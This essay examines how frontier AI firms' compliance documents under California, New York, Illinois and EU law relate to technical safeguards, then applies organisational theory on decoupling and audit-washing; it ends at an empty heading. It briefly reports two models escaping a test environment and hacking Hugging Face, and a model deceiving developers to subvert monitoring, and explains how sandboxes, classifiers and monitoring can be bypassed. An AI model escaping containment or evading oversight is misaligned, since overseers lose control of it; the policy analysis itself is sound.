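# How frontier AI firms' compliance documents relate to the technical limits on their models

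## What firms must write down, and what limits a model's behaviour

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train them on very large datasets and sell access to them for writing, programming, research and, increasingly, long tasks that the models carry out on their own. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and a model working unsupervised could cause damage that no user asked for. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws on how the firms manage severe risks, and these laws mostly require the firms to produce documents.

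A compliance document is a policy, report, completed template or signed statement that a firm produces to show a regulator or the public that it meets a rule or commitment. A technical constraint is a mechanism in the model, its software or its infrastructure that changes what the model does or what its actions can reach. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is a technical constraint, while a safety report that describes the filter is a compliance document. Regulators mostly see the report, and how much they can infer from it about the filter depends on what the law required the firm to write, who checks it, and some engineering.

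### The documents

The best-known of these documents is the frontier AI framework, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which a firm explains how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. A framework typically lists capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the firm commits to add safeguards or halt. A system card covers a single model. The firm publishes it with that model to report the model's test results and safeguards.

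Other documents go only to officials. Firms that follow the EU's Code of Practice send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI. In California, firms use a confidential portal to file incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services describes the portal in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law firm Cooley's note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds much the same set of documents in each jurisdiction.

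Security attestations are older than any of these laws. An attestation is a signed statement, by the firm or an outside assessor, that a specified control exists or works. Business customers have long asked software suppliers for attestations about information security.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The firm | Anyone | In California, nobody routinely; in Illinois, an outside auditor from 2028 |
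| System card | The firm | Anyone | In California, nobody routinely |
| Model Report (EU Code) | The firm | The AI Office | The AI Office |
| Internal-use risk summary (California) | The firm | A few state officials | The statute requires no review |
| Incident report (California) | The firm, or any member of the public | State officials | The Office of Emergency Services, which must review firms' reports |
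| Security attestation | The firm or an outside assessor | Mostly customers | The assessor, if there is one, within an agreed scope |

A law on compliance documents can require a firm to publish a text, carry out a process or prevent a result. The laws differ more in which of these they require than in which documents they call for.

### California: publish a framework and keep to it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

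A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the firm's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using its own models internally, such as a model getting round the firm's oversight. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear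 weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks, so a framework with a high threshold and light safeguards would satisfy the duty to publish. A firm must comply with the framework it publishes. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

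A firm must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model. It can instead publish a system card with the same contents. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, so a firm that uses a new model only among its own staff does not have to publish a report. It must, however, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The office that receives them must limit access to them, but it has no duty to review them, because its duty to review covers only incident reports.

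The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A firm that falsely stated that a safeguard was on could therefore have a plausible defence if the policy writer reasonably believed the statement, even if an engineer knew the safeguard was off.

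Firms must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a firm whose weights were stolen would have nothing to report under this section if the theft had not yet led to either. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only at the scale given above. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

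Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, in proportion to its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The heavier duties apply only to firms with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a single violation can cost such a firm no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the committee, the changes made "to address opposition concerns" included removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, although Anthropic supported the bill. The changes left the duty to write the documents mostly in place, but removed outside checks and reduced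 the penalty for a bad document.

SB 53 therefore requires firms to write documents and follow a process they choose themselves. It penalises firms for a missing or non-compliant document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of their own framework, but not for the harm itself. If a firm's model contributed to a disaster, the firm would have to report it to the state, but would face a penalty under this act only if it had also misreported, failed to report or broken its framework. Other law, such as the law of negligence, would still apply. A firm could make a result legally binding on itself by promising it in its framework, so firms have a fairly good reason to promise procedures instead.

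The act also protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities that the firm has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. These employees are among the few people who can compare the framework with the technical limits on the firm's models. The final bill dropped the same protection for contractors.

### The European Union: duties that reach the model

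The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four duties in Article 55(1): providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model digitally and physically. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but a Code of Practice that the Commission released in July 2025 gives more. A group of independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The Code is voluntary, and providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

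A signatory commits to a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the frameworks in California, and to a Model Report for each model. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the framework must include criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, and the signatory must redo its risk assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is doubt about the framework or the firm's adherence to it. The signatory sends the Model Report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market. The Code also mentions particular kinds of technical constraint as examples of suitable safeguards, such as filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages, whereas SB 53 refers only to "mitigations".

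According to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the duties have applied since August 2025 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with models already on the market following in 2027. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Gao, 2026; Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A firm with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

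By December 2026 the Office had begun to use the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the "simple request" was less simple than it sounded. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

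The Office has limited capacity to use its powers. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The Office also still depends heavily on what firms choose to tell it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a corporate blog post.

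European law mainly requires a process, in which a provider must evaluate its model and assess and mitigate the risks. But it comes closer to requiring a result than any of the American laws, because officials can test the model itself and order changes based on what they find, even if the provider followed its framework. There is little record so far to show how often 36 people can do this.

### New York and Illinois

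New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act closely follow California's law, with nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. New York's legislature at first passed an audit requirement too, but it was dropped in later negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

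Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). The law also sets a separate penalty for repeat violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

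The Illinois auditor compares a firm's conduct with the firm's own framework. This is a real gain, because somebody verifies that the firm has met its procedural duty. But that duty does not cover results, so an auditor could correctly find full compliance with a framework that protects nobody. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois approach to securities regulation, in which the state makes a company disclose information and leaves investors to judge whether the shares are any good.

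California has since taken some steps towards outside checks. Two laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, set criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations and create a state registry of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so the audits do not cover whether the model is safe. At federal level, the White House and leading firms have so far agreed a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path toward self-regulation.

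### The case for rules that begin with disclosure

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends laws that rely on documents, such as SB 53, as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a detailed rule written now may entrench a policy that does not work, but waiting for certainty leaves society exposed. Firms also hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Legislators can then use the disclosures to write better rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

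John Bailey reaches a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws. He calls compulsory disclosure "the right starting point", arguing that detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. Modest rules have also been easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what industry already does became law.

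Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues instead that "mere transparency is insufficient", citing the firms' statements that their models now pose greater biological risks. The two sides partly agree, since Ziosi and colleagues also write that SB 53 should not be the last step. They disagree about how long disclosure can be enough on its own.

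The evidence argument has a premise that deserves more attention than the slogan. Disclosures help officials to write better rules only if they carry information about what the safeguards do. If firms describe their safeguards too loosely for anyone to test the description, then several years of filings will teach the state a great deal about how firms write. And the "verify" half is thin in the California statute. The state has no power under SB 53 to examine a model and cannot require an audit; it has incident reports, confidential summaries, whistleblowers and the possibility of a lawsuit. The narrow definition of an incident makes matters worse, because near misses are the cheapest evidence there is and most of them fall outside it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its evaluation system and to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches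 the government. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another, Michael Chen, now works at the state office that receives the filings.)

### What limits a model

Readers can judge whether a description is informative only if they know what it describes. Compliance documents are hard to read mostly because the main technical constraints act in different places.

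Training changes the model itself. A firm first trains a model to predict text, and can remove dangerous material, such as laboratory protocols for pathogens, from the data beforehand. People or other models then score the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers, including refusals of harmful requests, become more likely. The resulting tendencies stay with the model wherever it runs, which is the great advantage of training over every other constraint. But they are only tendencies, so an unusual phrasing or a long, misleading conversation can get past them, and anyone who holds the weights can often train the refusals away.

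Classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller models, that screen what goes into and comes out of the main model. An input classifier reads each request and estimates how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category; an output classifier does the same with the answer as the model produces it. If the score passes a cut-off, the software blocks the exchange. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a strict one stops more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, such as questions from chemistry students. A classifier also works only on traffic that passes through it. If engineers connect a customer, a research team or an internal tool to the model by another route, the model responds as it would without the classifier.

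Access limits restrict who can use a model and how much, without changing how the model behaves. The firm may verify identities, cap the number of requests, release a model first to a small group, or reserve the model's most dangerous abilities for approved users such as security researchers. The protection is about as good as the firm's vetting, and someone with an approved user's stolen password can get past it.

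Sandboxes matter most for agents, which are models that run programs and use tools over many steps. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where the agent can write files and execute code, but the surrounding software blocks connections to the internet, or to anything not on an approved list. A good sandbox prevents a misbehaving agent from doing harm, but it doesn't correct the agent's behaviour. A single connection left open by mistake removes much of this protection, and the mistake may go unnoticed until an agent finds it.

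In monitoring, people or programs check records of what the model did for signs of misuse or of the model evading its instructions. Monitoring limits behaviour only if it leads to an intervention. A program that can halt an agent in the middle of a task directly limits what the agent does. A monthly review of a sample of logs mainly shows the firm what has already happened, though it may lead the firm to close an account or retrain the model.

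Finally, firms protect the model's weights to keep people from copying or altering the model. They encrypt the files, restrict which staff can reach them and watch for large transfers out of the data centre. This protection doesn't change the answers users receive, but the other limits depend on it. A thief who runs a stolen copy on other machines avoids the firm's classifiers, access limits and monitoring, and can then train the model to stop refusing requests.

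### What a security certificate covers

Software companies commonly have two kinds of security attestation. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and confidentiality. The weaker type of report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and the stronger type also covers whether they operated over a period of months. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, confirms that a company runs a system for managing information security within a stated scope.

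An information security certificate covers unauthorised access to a firm's systems, not what its model does for authorised users. An assessor may find that only authorised engineers can reach the servers, that staff log in with hardware keys, and that a second person reviews every code change. The same firm's model can still give a stranger with a valid account competent help with a nerve agent. In information security terms that request is ordinary, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked.

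The laws treat securing a model and limiting its risks as separate requirements. The ten matters in SB 53 include separate items for the cybersecurity of unreleased weights, mitigations for catastrophic risk, and internal use. Article 55 of the AI Act also separates securing the model from mitigating its risks. A firm's ISO certificate therefore falls under a different requirement from the one that covers dangerous outputs.

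The certificate is still relevant. Evidence that the weights are hard to steal is also evidence that the model will keep running under the other constraints. And if the assessment covers the servers that run a classifier, a finding that nobody can change their settings without approval gives some assurance that nobody has quietly disabled the classifier. The assessor does not check whether the classifier catches anything.

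### An invented example

The following firm and its figures are invented. The firm truthfully states in its framework that it screens public traffic for requests that could contribute to catastrophic harm. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests in that traffic. Public traffic carries 90% of all harmful requests to the firm's models. The other 10% come from internal use by its employees, contractors or automated agents, and the firm does not screen internal use.

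For every 1,000 harmful requests, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Route | Harmful requests | Stopped by the filter | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traffic | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Internal use | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 855 | 145 |

The share of requests stopped is coverage multiplied by the catch rate, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%. The framework's sentence is true, but a reader who took its 95% figure to describe the whole firm would expect 50 requests in 1,000 to get through. The actual number is 145, and 100 of those get through because they fall outside the coverage, which the sentence does not mention.

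On these figures, the firm would do more good by extending the filter to internal use than by improving it. If the existing filter also covered internal use and worked equally well there, 50 in 1,000 harmful requests would get through. If engineers instead improved the filter until it caught 99% of harmful public requests, 109 would get through, because internal requests would still bypass it. The better catch rate would look more impressive in a system card, but even a perfect filter on public traffic alone would stop only 90% of harmful requests.

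Readers of compliance documents tend to merge five questions that need separate answers. The first is whether the control is stated. It is, and anyone can confirm this by reading the framework. The second is whether the control is built. In the example it is, but confirming that would require seeing the software or talking to the people who wrote it. The third is whether it is switched on. Answering that takes records of the running system over time, since a filter can be off during an outage or for a favoured customer. If it had been off for a tenth of public traffic, with harmful requests spread evenly, the framework's wording would have been the same, but the share stopped would have been 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 77%.

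In this example, the filter is not applied everywhere. Whether a filter covers everything is the hardest question to settle from outside, because it requires a complete list of the routes by which anyone or anything can reach the model, and only the firm can draw one up. On public traffic, the filter is 95% effective by count, but that figure is stipulated. A real firm would have to estimate it on a set of test requests, and real attackers would adapt to the filter. One missed request from a capable person may also matter more than a hundred caught from casual users. A real firm also wouldn't know that 90% of harmful requests came through public traffic, since it can hardly count harmful requests on a route where it does not look for them.

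The invented firm probably complies with SB 53, because it has published a framework and follows it. The act requires it to describe its approach to risks from internal use, but a sentence about periodic assessment might well be enough, and the act does not require it to screen traffic from its own staff and agents. The Attorney General could argue that the firm's statement about public traffic was misleading by omission, and the firm would reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would check whether the firm screens public traffic as its framework states, find that it does, and could properly report compliance. The AI Office could go further if it thought to request the list of routes and test the model itself.

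## Theories of why documents and practice come apart

Nobody at the hypothetical firm lied about its filter or had to plan the gap between the filter and the sentence describing it. Scholars of organisations have argued since the 1970s about why such gaps are common. Most of them studied schools, hospitals, personnel departments and accountants, so they offer arguments rather than findings about frontier AI, and their premises need to be checked against it. They call these gaps decoupling. The term covers both a gap between formal policy and daily practice and a gap between a practice that people carry out and the result they wanted from it.

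### Documents adopted for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that something other than the need to coordinate work must explain why organisations have so much formal structure. The standard view was that departments, policies and written procedures exist because they coordinate the work. Field researchers, however, kept finding that people broke the rules, that managers left decisions unimplemented, and that inspections were too vague to control anything.

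1. An organisation needs the support of outsiders, such as funders, courts and the state, as well as efficient work.
2. Society supplies ready-made ideas of what a responsible organisation has (a safety department, say), and outsiders support organisations that have these things whether or not they work.
3. Organisations therefore adopt them, and those that do so survive better.
4. The adopted structures often conflict with the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly.
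5. An organisation that enforced its structures strictly would disrupt its work and put the conflict on show, while one that dropped them would lose support.
6. So it keeps the structures and lets the work go on separately.

Step 6 is decoupling, in which managers hand work to professionals without looking closely, state goals vaguely and gather little data on results. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," since a hospital can always show that it has treated someone. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and government departments cooperate because a stable relationship suits them better than inspection does. The California office that receives summaries of internal-use risk, with no duty to review them, fits this description well. Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and they think staff who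 believe in the structure often work hard, informally, to keep things running.

The argument is strongest where outsiders cannot evaluate the output, as with an education. This is true of part of what a frontier AI firm sells. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but cannot easily check whether it will avoid doing harm. If the theory is right, managers will control a model's abilities tightly and its safeguards loosely, and firms' frameworks will resemble one another more than their practices do. Premise 4 also looks sound here, since strict filters block questions from chemistry students and long rounds of safety tests delay launches.

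Meyer and Rowan had no new data, but they proposed ways to test their theory, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firmwide coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. Finding that a safeguard is missing therefore doesn't establish why. The firm may have meant to deceive, or the policy team's memo may never have reached the engineers.

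### Legal rewards for looking compliant

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American civil rights law was ambiguous because it forbade discrimination without defining what a compliant employer looks like, and that employers responded by creating visible structures. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), she traced personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary management look illegitimate, which pushed employers towards due-process procedures. These procedures can protect employees, but they can also be symbolic compliance, in which an employer has the procedure and continues to discriminate.

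Once most large employers have grievance procedures, judges begin to treat having one as a sign that the employer obeys the law. The regulated organisations have then partly shaped the law that regulates them, which Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) call legal endogeneity in *When Organizations Rule*. They tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' structures as the decades passed, and deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory required a ruling on unobservable attributes of the organisation. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, add that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of that difference may arise because judges reason less carefully in weaker cases,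 and cases that settled produced no opinions to study, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

A judge cannot observe whether a firm's safeguards are adequate. The process may also have started earlier than it did in employment law, with legislators rather than judges. CSIS found that the state AI bills that passed mirror existing industry practice. That evidence is ambiguous, because copying a good practice would have produced the same statute as copying an empty one.

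The law professor Kimberly Krawiec gives a financial explanation, in contrast to Edelman's focus on legitimacy. In many fields, American law reduces a company's liability if the company can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argues that the features courts look for, such as a code of conduct, training and a hotline, are easy to copy, and that judges can hardly tell after a violation whether they worked. A firm that profits from misconduct can therefore pay for these features and receive a lower penalty without reducing the misconduct. Honest firms have to pay for them too, because courts treat firms without them harshly.

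Under the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, an effective compliance programme can cut an organisation's fine by up to 60%. The court sets a base fine and multiplies it by between 0.05 and 4, depending on the organisation's culpability, so a base fine of $10 million could become anything from $500,000 to $40 million. Early drafts gave no credit for compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for it. They had a model in the defence industry, where 55 contractors had adopted ethics codes after a billing scandal in the 1980s. Krawiec describes this as a largely successful effort to fend off federal regulators. Only two organisations received the reduction between 1994 and 2001, but 53% of respondents to a survey of corporate ethics officers said the guidelines had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics.

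Krawiec explains the spread of these programmes by comparing law to an incomplete contract. Legislators leave gaps, which the regulated firms and their advisers fill. Lawyers and compliance consultants have an incentive to read vague law as requiring more of what they sell, as long as the reading also suits the client. Courts and agencies then approve the result because they lack the time and expertise to tell a self-serving reading from a good one. SB 53 deliberately leaves such gaps. The act doesn't make a firm's framework a defence against other claims, but a firm sued for negligence would surely cite its framework.

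The evidence that such programmes are cosmetic is limited. Krawiec found only three large studies of the structures that the guidelines recommend, and none showed that they deterred illegality. In the most recent, firms with more of these structures had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law, and the researchers suspected window-dressing. But the correlation could run the other way, because firms already in trouble build programmes, as the defence contractors did. Krawiec concludes, more modestly than the title suggests, that most managers probably want to prevent violations but that the evidence does not justify the legal credit. If the theory is right, many firms practise proxy compliance, meeting the visible requirement while doing less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

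### Firms remade for the auditor

In the theories described so far, documents leave the work mostly unchanged. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, worried about the opposite in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. He argues that watching doctors treat patients or lecturers teach would cost too much, so auditors check the organisation's own system of control instead. The organisation must therefore make itself auditable by producing records that an auditor can check.

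Power saw two ways auditing could go wrong. The organisation may set up an office to deal with auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may colonise the work, so that professionals focus on what leaves a good record. Because hardly anyone can tell a good audit from a bad one, a scandal usually leads to demands for more auditing rather than doubts about it.

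The security certificates described earlier are a clear case of checking a system of control. Colonisation would be harder to spot. Suppose a safety team can either run another ten thousand standard test prompts, which yield a refusal rate for the system card, or follow up an engineer's suspicion that the model behaves strangely late in long tasks. The refusal rate is easy to audit, while the suspicion may come to nothing. A colonised team always runs the prompts, and its documents describe its practice exactly, so comparing the two would reveal no fault. Power argued from cases and did not measure how often colonisation happens, so it is a plausible worry for AI, but its frequency is unknown.

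### Policies that people carry out to no effect

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell distinguish two gaps that earlier writers had treated as one. The familiar one is policy-practice decoupling, where people do not follow a rule, and the other is means-ends decoupling, where they follow it but it does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two. Demands for accountability and transparency have made it harder to adopt a policy without following it, so organisations increasingly follow their own policies. These demands have also spread into areas where nobody knows which practices produce which results. Organisations then monitor their activities more and more closely without learning whether they work. They also become more complex internally, reform themselves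 continually, and divert resources from their core goals.

The management scholar Frank Wijen, in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), names three conditions that put a field in this position: causes interact in ways nobody fully understands, participants' practices vary widely, and outsiders cannot see those practices. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. A model's behaviour depends on its training, instructions, tools and user at once; firms combine their safeguards differently; and outsiders cannot see most internal use.

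Wijen argues that preventing policy-practice decoupling can make means-ends decoupling worse. To stop firms from adopting a standard in name only, its designers need specific, uniform requirements with strict monitoring and real penalties. But in an opaque field, such requirements are often wrong for the case at hand, and they prevent people with local knowledge from doing something better. His main example is Fairtrade certification's ban on child labour. The ban is clear and checkable, but critics of the scheme report farmers' warnings that enforcing it could cut a poor family's income and with it the children's chance of going to school. A standard that limited children's hours and required the employer to provide schooling might serve them better but would be harder to check.

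In AI, a regulator frustrated by vague frameworks might require every firm to run an input classifier that catches 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Firms would comply, and auditors could confirm it. But engineers would tune their classifiers to that set, and a firm whose main risk came from agents running inside its own network would put its effort into the classifier instead of that risk.

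Wijen thinks designers can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. They can trace a rule's side effects before adopting it, select and train participants who share its purpose, and supplement a few universal principles with special rules for different settings. His argument is conceptual, illustrated with examples but not tested, and he limits it to opaque fields. He says strict doping tests, for example, need not undermine fair play in athletics. Some AI safeguards are also fairly transparent. A uniform rule on whether firms encrypt their model weights would probably do little damage.

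### What accountability would need

Publishing compliance documents does not by itself make a firm accountable in the sense used by the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens. His article about public institutions, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens held that transparency helps accountability but is not enough for it, since people can publish information without any particular body having to scrutinise it.

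A published framework supplies little of what accountability requires. It identifies the firm as the actor and gives any future judge a standard to apply, which is valuable even though the firm chose the standard. But a framework mostly sets out what the firm intends to do, while an account covers what it did. A system card or an incident report comes closer to an account. The framework also provides no forum to which the firm must answer, unless the public counts as one, and members of the public cannot make a firm answer their questions.

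Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a firm can publish a great deal without being answerable to anyone, so the law has to provide the rest. SB 53 allows for penalties, but no official routinely questions firms. Illinois adds an auditor to question them from 2028. The EU has every part of the definition in place on paper, but its AI Office has few staff. The definition can't be used to judge whether any of these arrangements reduces harm.

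### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman, a law professor, and Julia Tréhu, a policy researcher, warned in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that an outside audit may only appear to fill the gaps in Bovens's scheme. Audit-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", is the use of a weak or ill-defined audit to claim credit for compliance that the audit does not establish. The danger arises because the word "audit" has authority from its use in accountancy, yet people apply it to anything from a firm's self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. Goodman and Tréhu call the expectation that algorithmic audits will work like established financial audits "fanciful at this stage". They ask four questions of any audit, and a vague answer to any of them lets the audited firm overclaim.

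When a firm audits its own system, its staff have full access and can change the system before release, but outsiders cannot verify what they report. An auditor hired by the firm is more independent, though perhaps not independent enough. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, and critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope. Readers could see the result only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. Without agreed qualifications for auditors or a test of independence, a firm can call almost any review independent. Goodman and Tréhu cite an estimate by Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, that only 10 to 20 reputable auditing firms existed.

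If an audit contract does not specify which parts of an AI system will be examined and at what stage, the firm can describe a check of one part as a check of the whole. An AI system includes training data, code, the people who can override it and the business that deploys it, and it changes over time. An auditor may examine one component in one month. The invented firm could commission an honest audit of its public filter and then announce that its safeguards had passed, although most of the harmful requests that got through came by a route the auditor did not examine.

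An audit might test compliance with a law, test whether a system works as its maker represents, or help developers improve their own processes. Firms can present a pass on a narrow objective as if it were a pass on a broad one. After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission has often required companies to obtain outside assessments. Goodman and Tréhu distinguish these from audits because the assessor compares the company with its own goals, not with an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which court rulings suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. By Goodman and Tréhu's distinction, an Illinois auditor who compares a firm with its own framework performs an assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar weakness, since auditors of large platforms check that the platform assessed its risks and that its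 safeguards are consistent with its own findings.

If auditors have no common method, the result depends on which test the auditor chooses, and nobody can compare one firm's pass with another's. To take invented figures again, the same filter might stop 95% of plainly worded harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones. Both figures would be accurate, but the firm would strongly prefer to publish the higher one.

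Their longest case fits the label badly, because the audit did not whitewash the company. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' 89-page final report of 2020 was scathing. They called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But the company had promised no changes in advance, and its chief operating officer replied that it would not make every change the auditors called for. The audit had an independent questioner and a harsh judgement, but it lacked the consequences that Bovens requires.

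Goodman and Tréhu chose their cases to illustrate the risk of audit-washing, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs. Their remedy is clear standards, like those that financial auditors developed over about a century with help from the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Such standards would address overclaiming, but they face Wijen's trade-off, because a standard that specifies exactly what the auditor must check can focus attention on the wrong things.

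### The case for letting firms write their own plans

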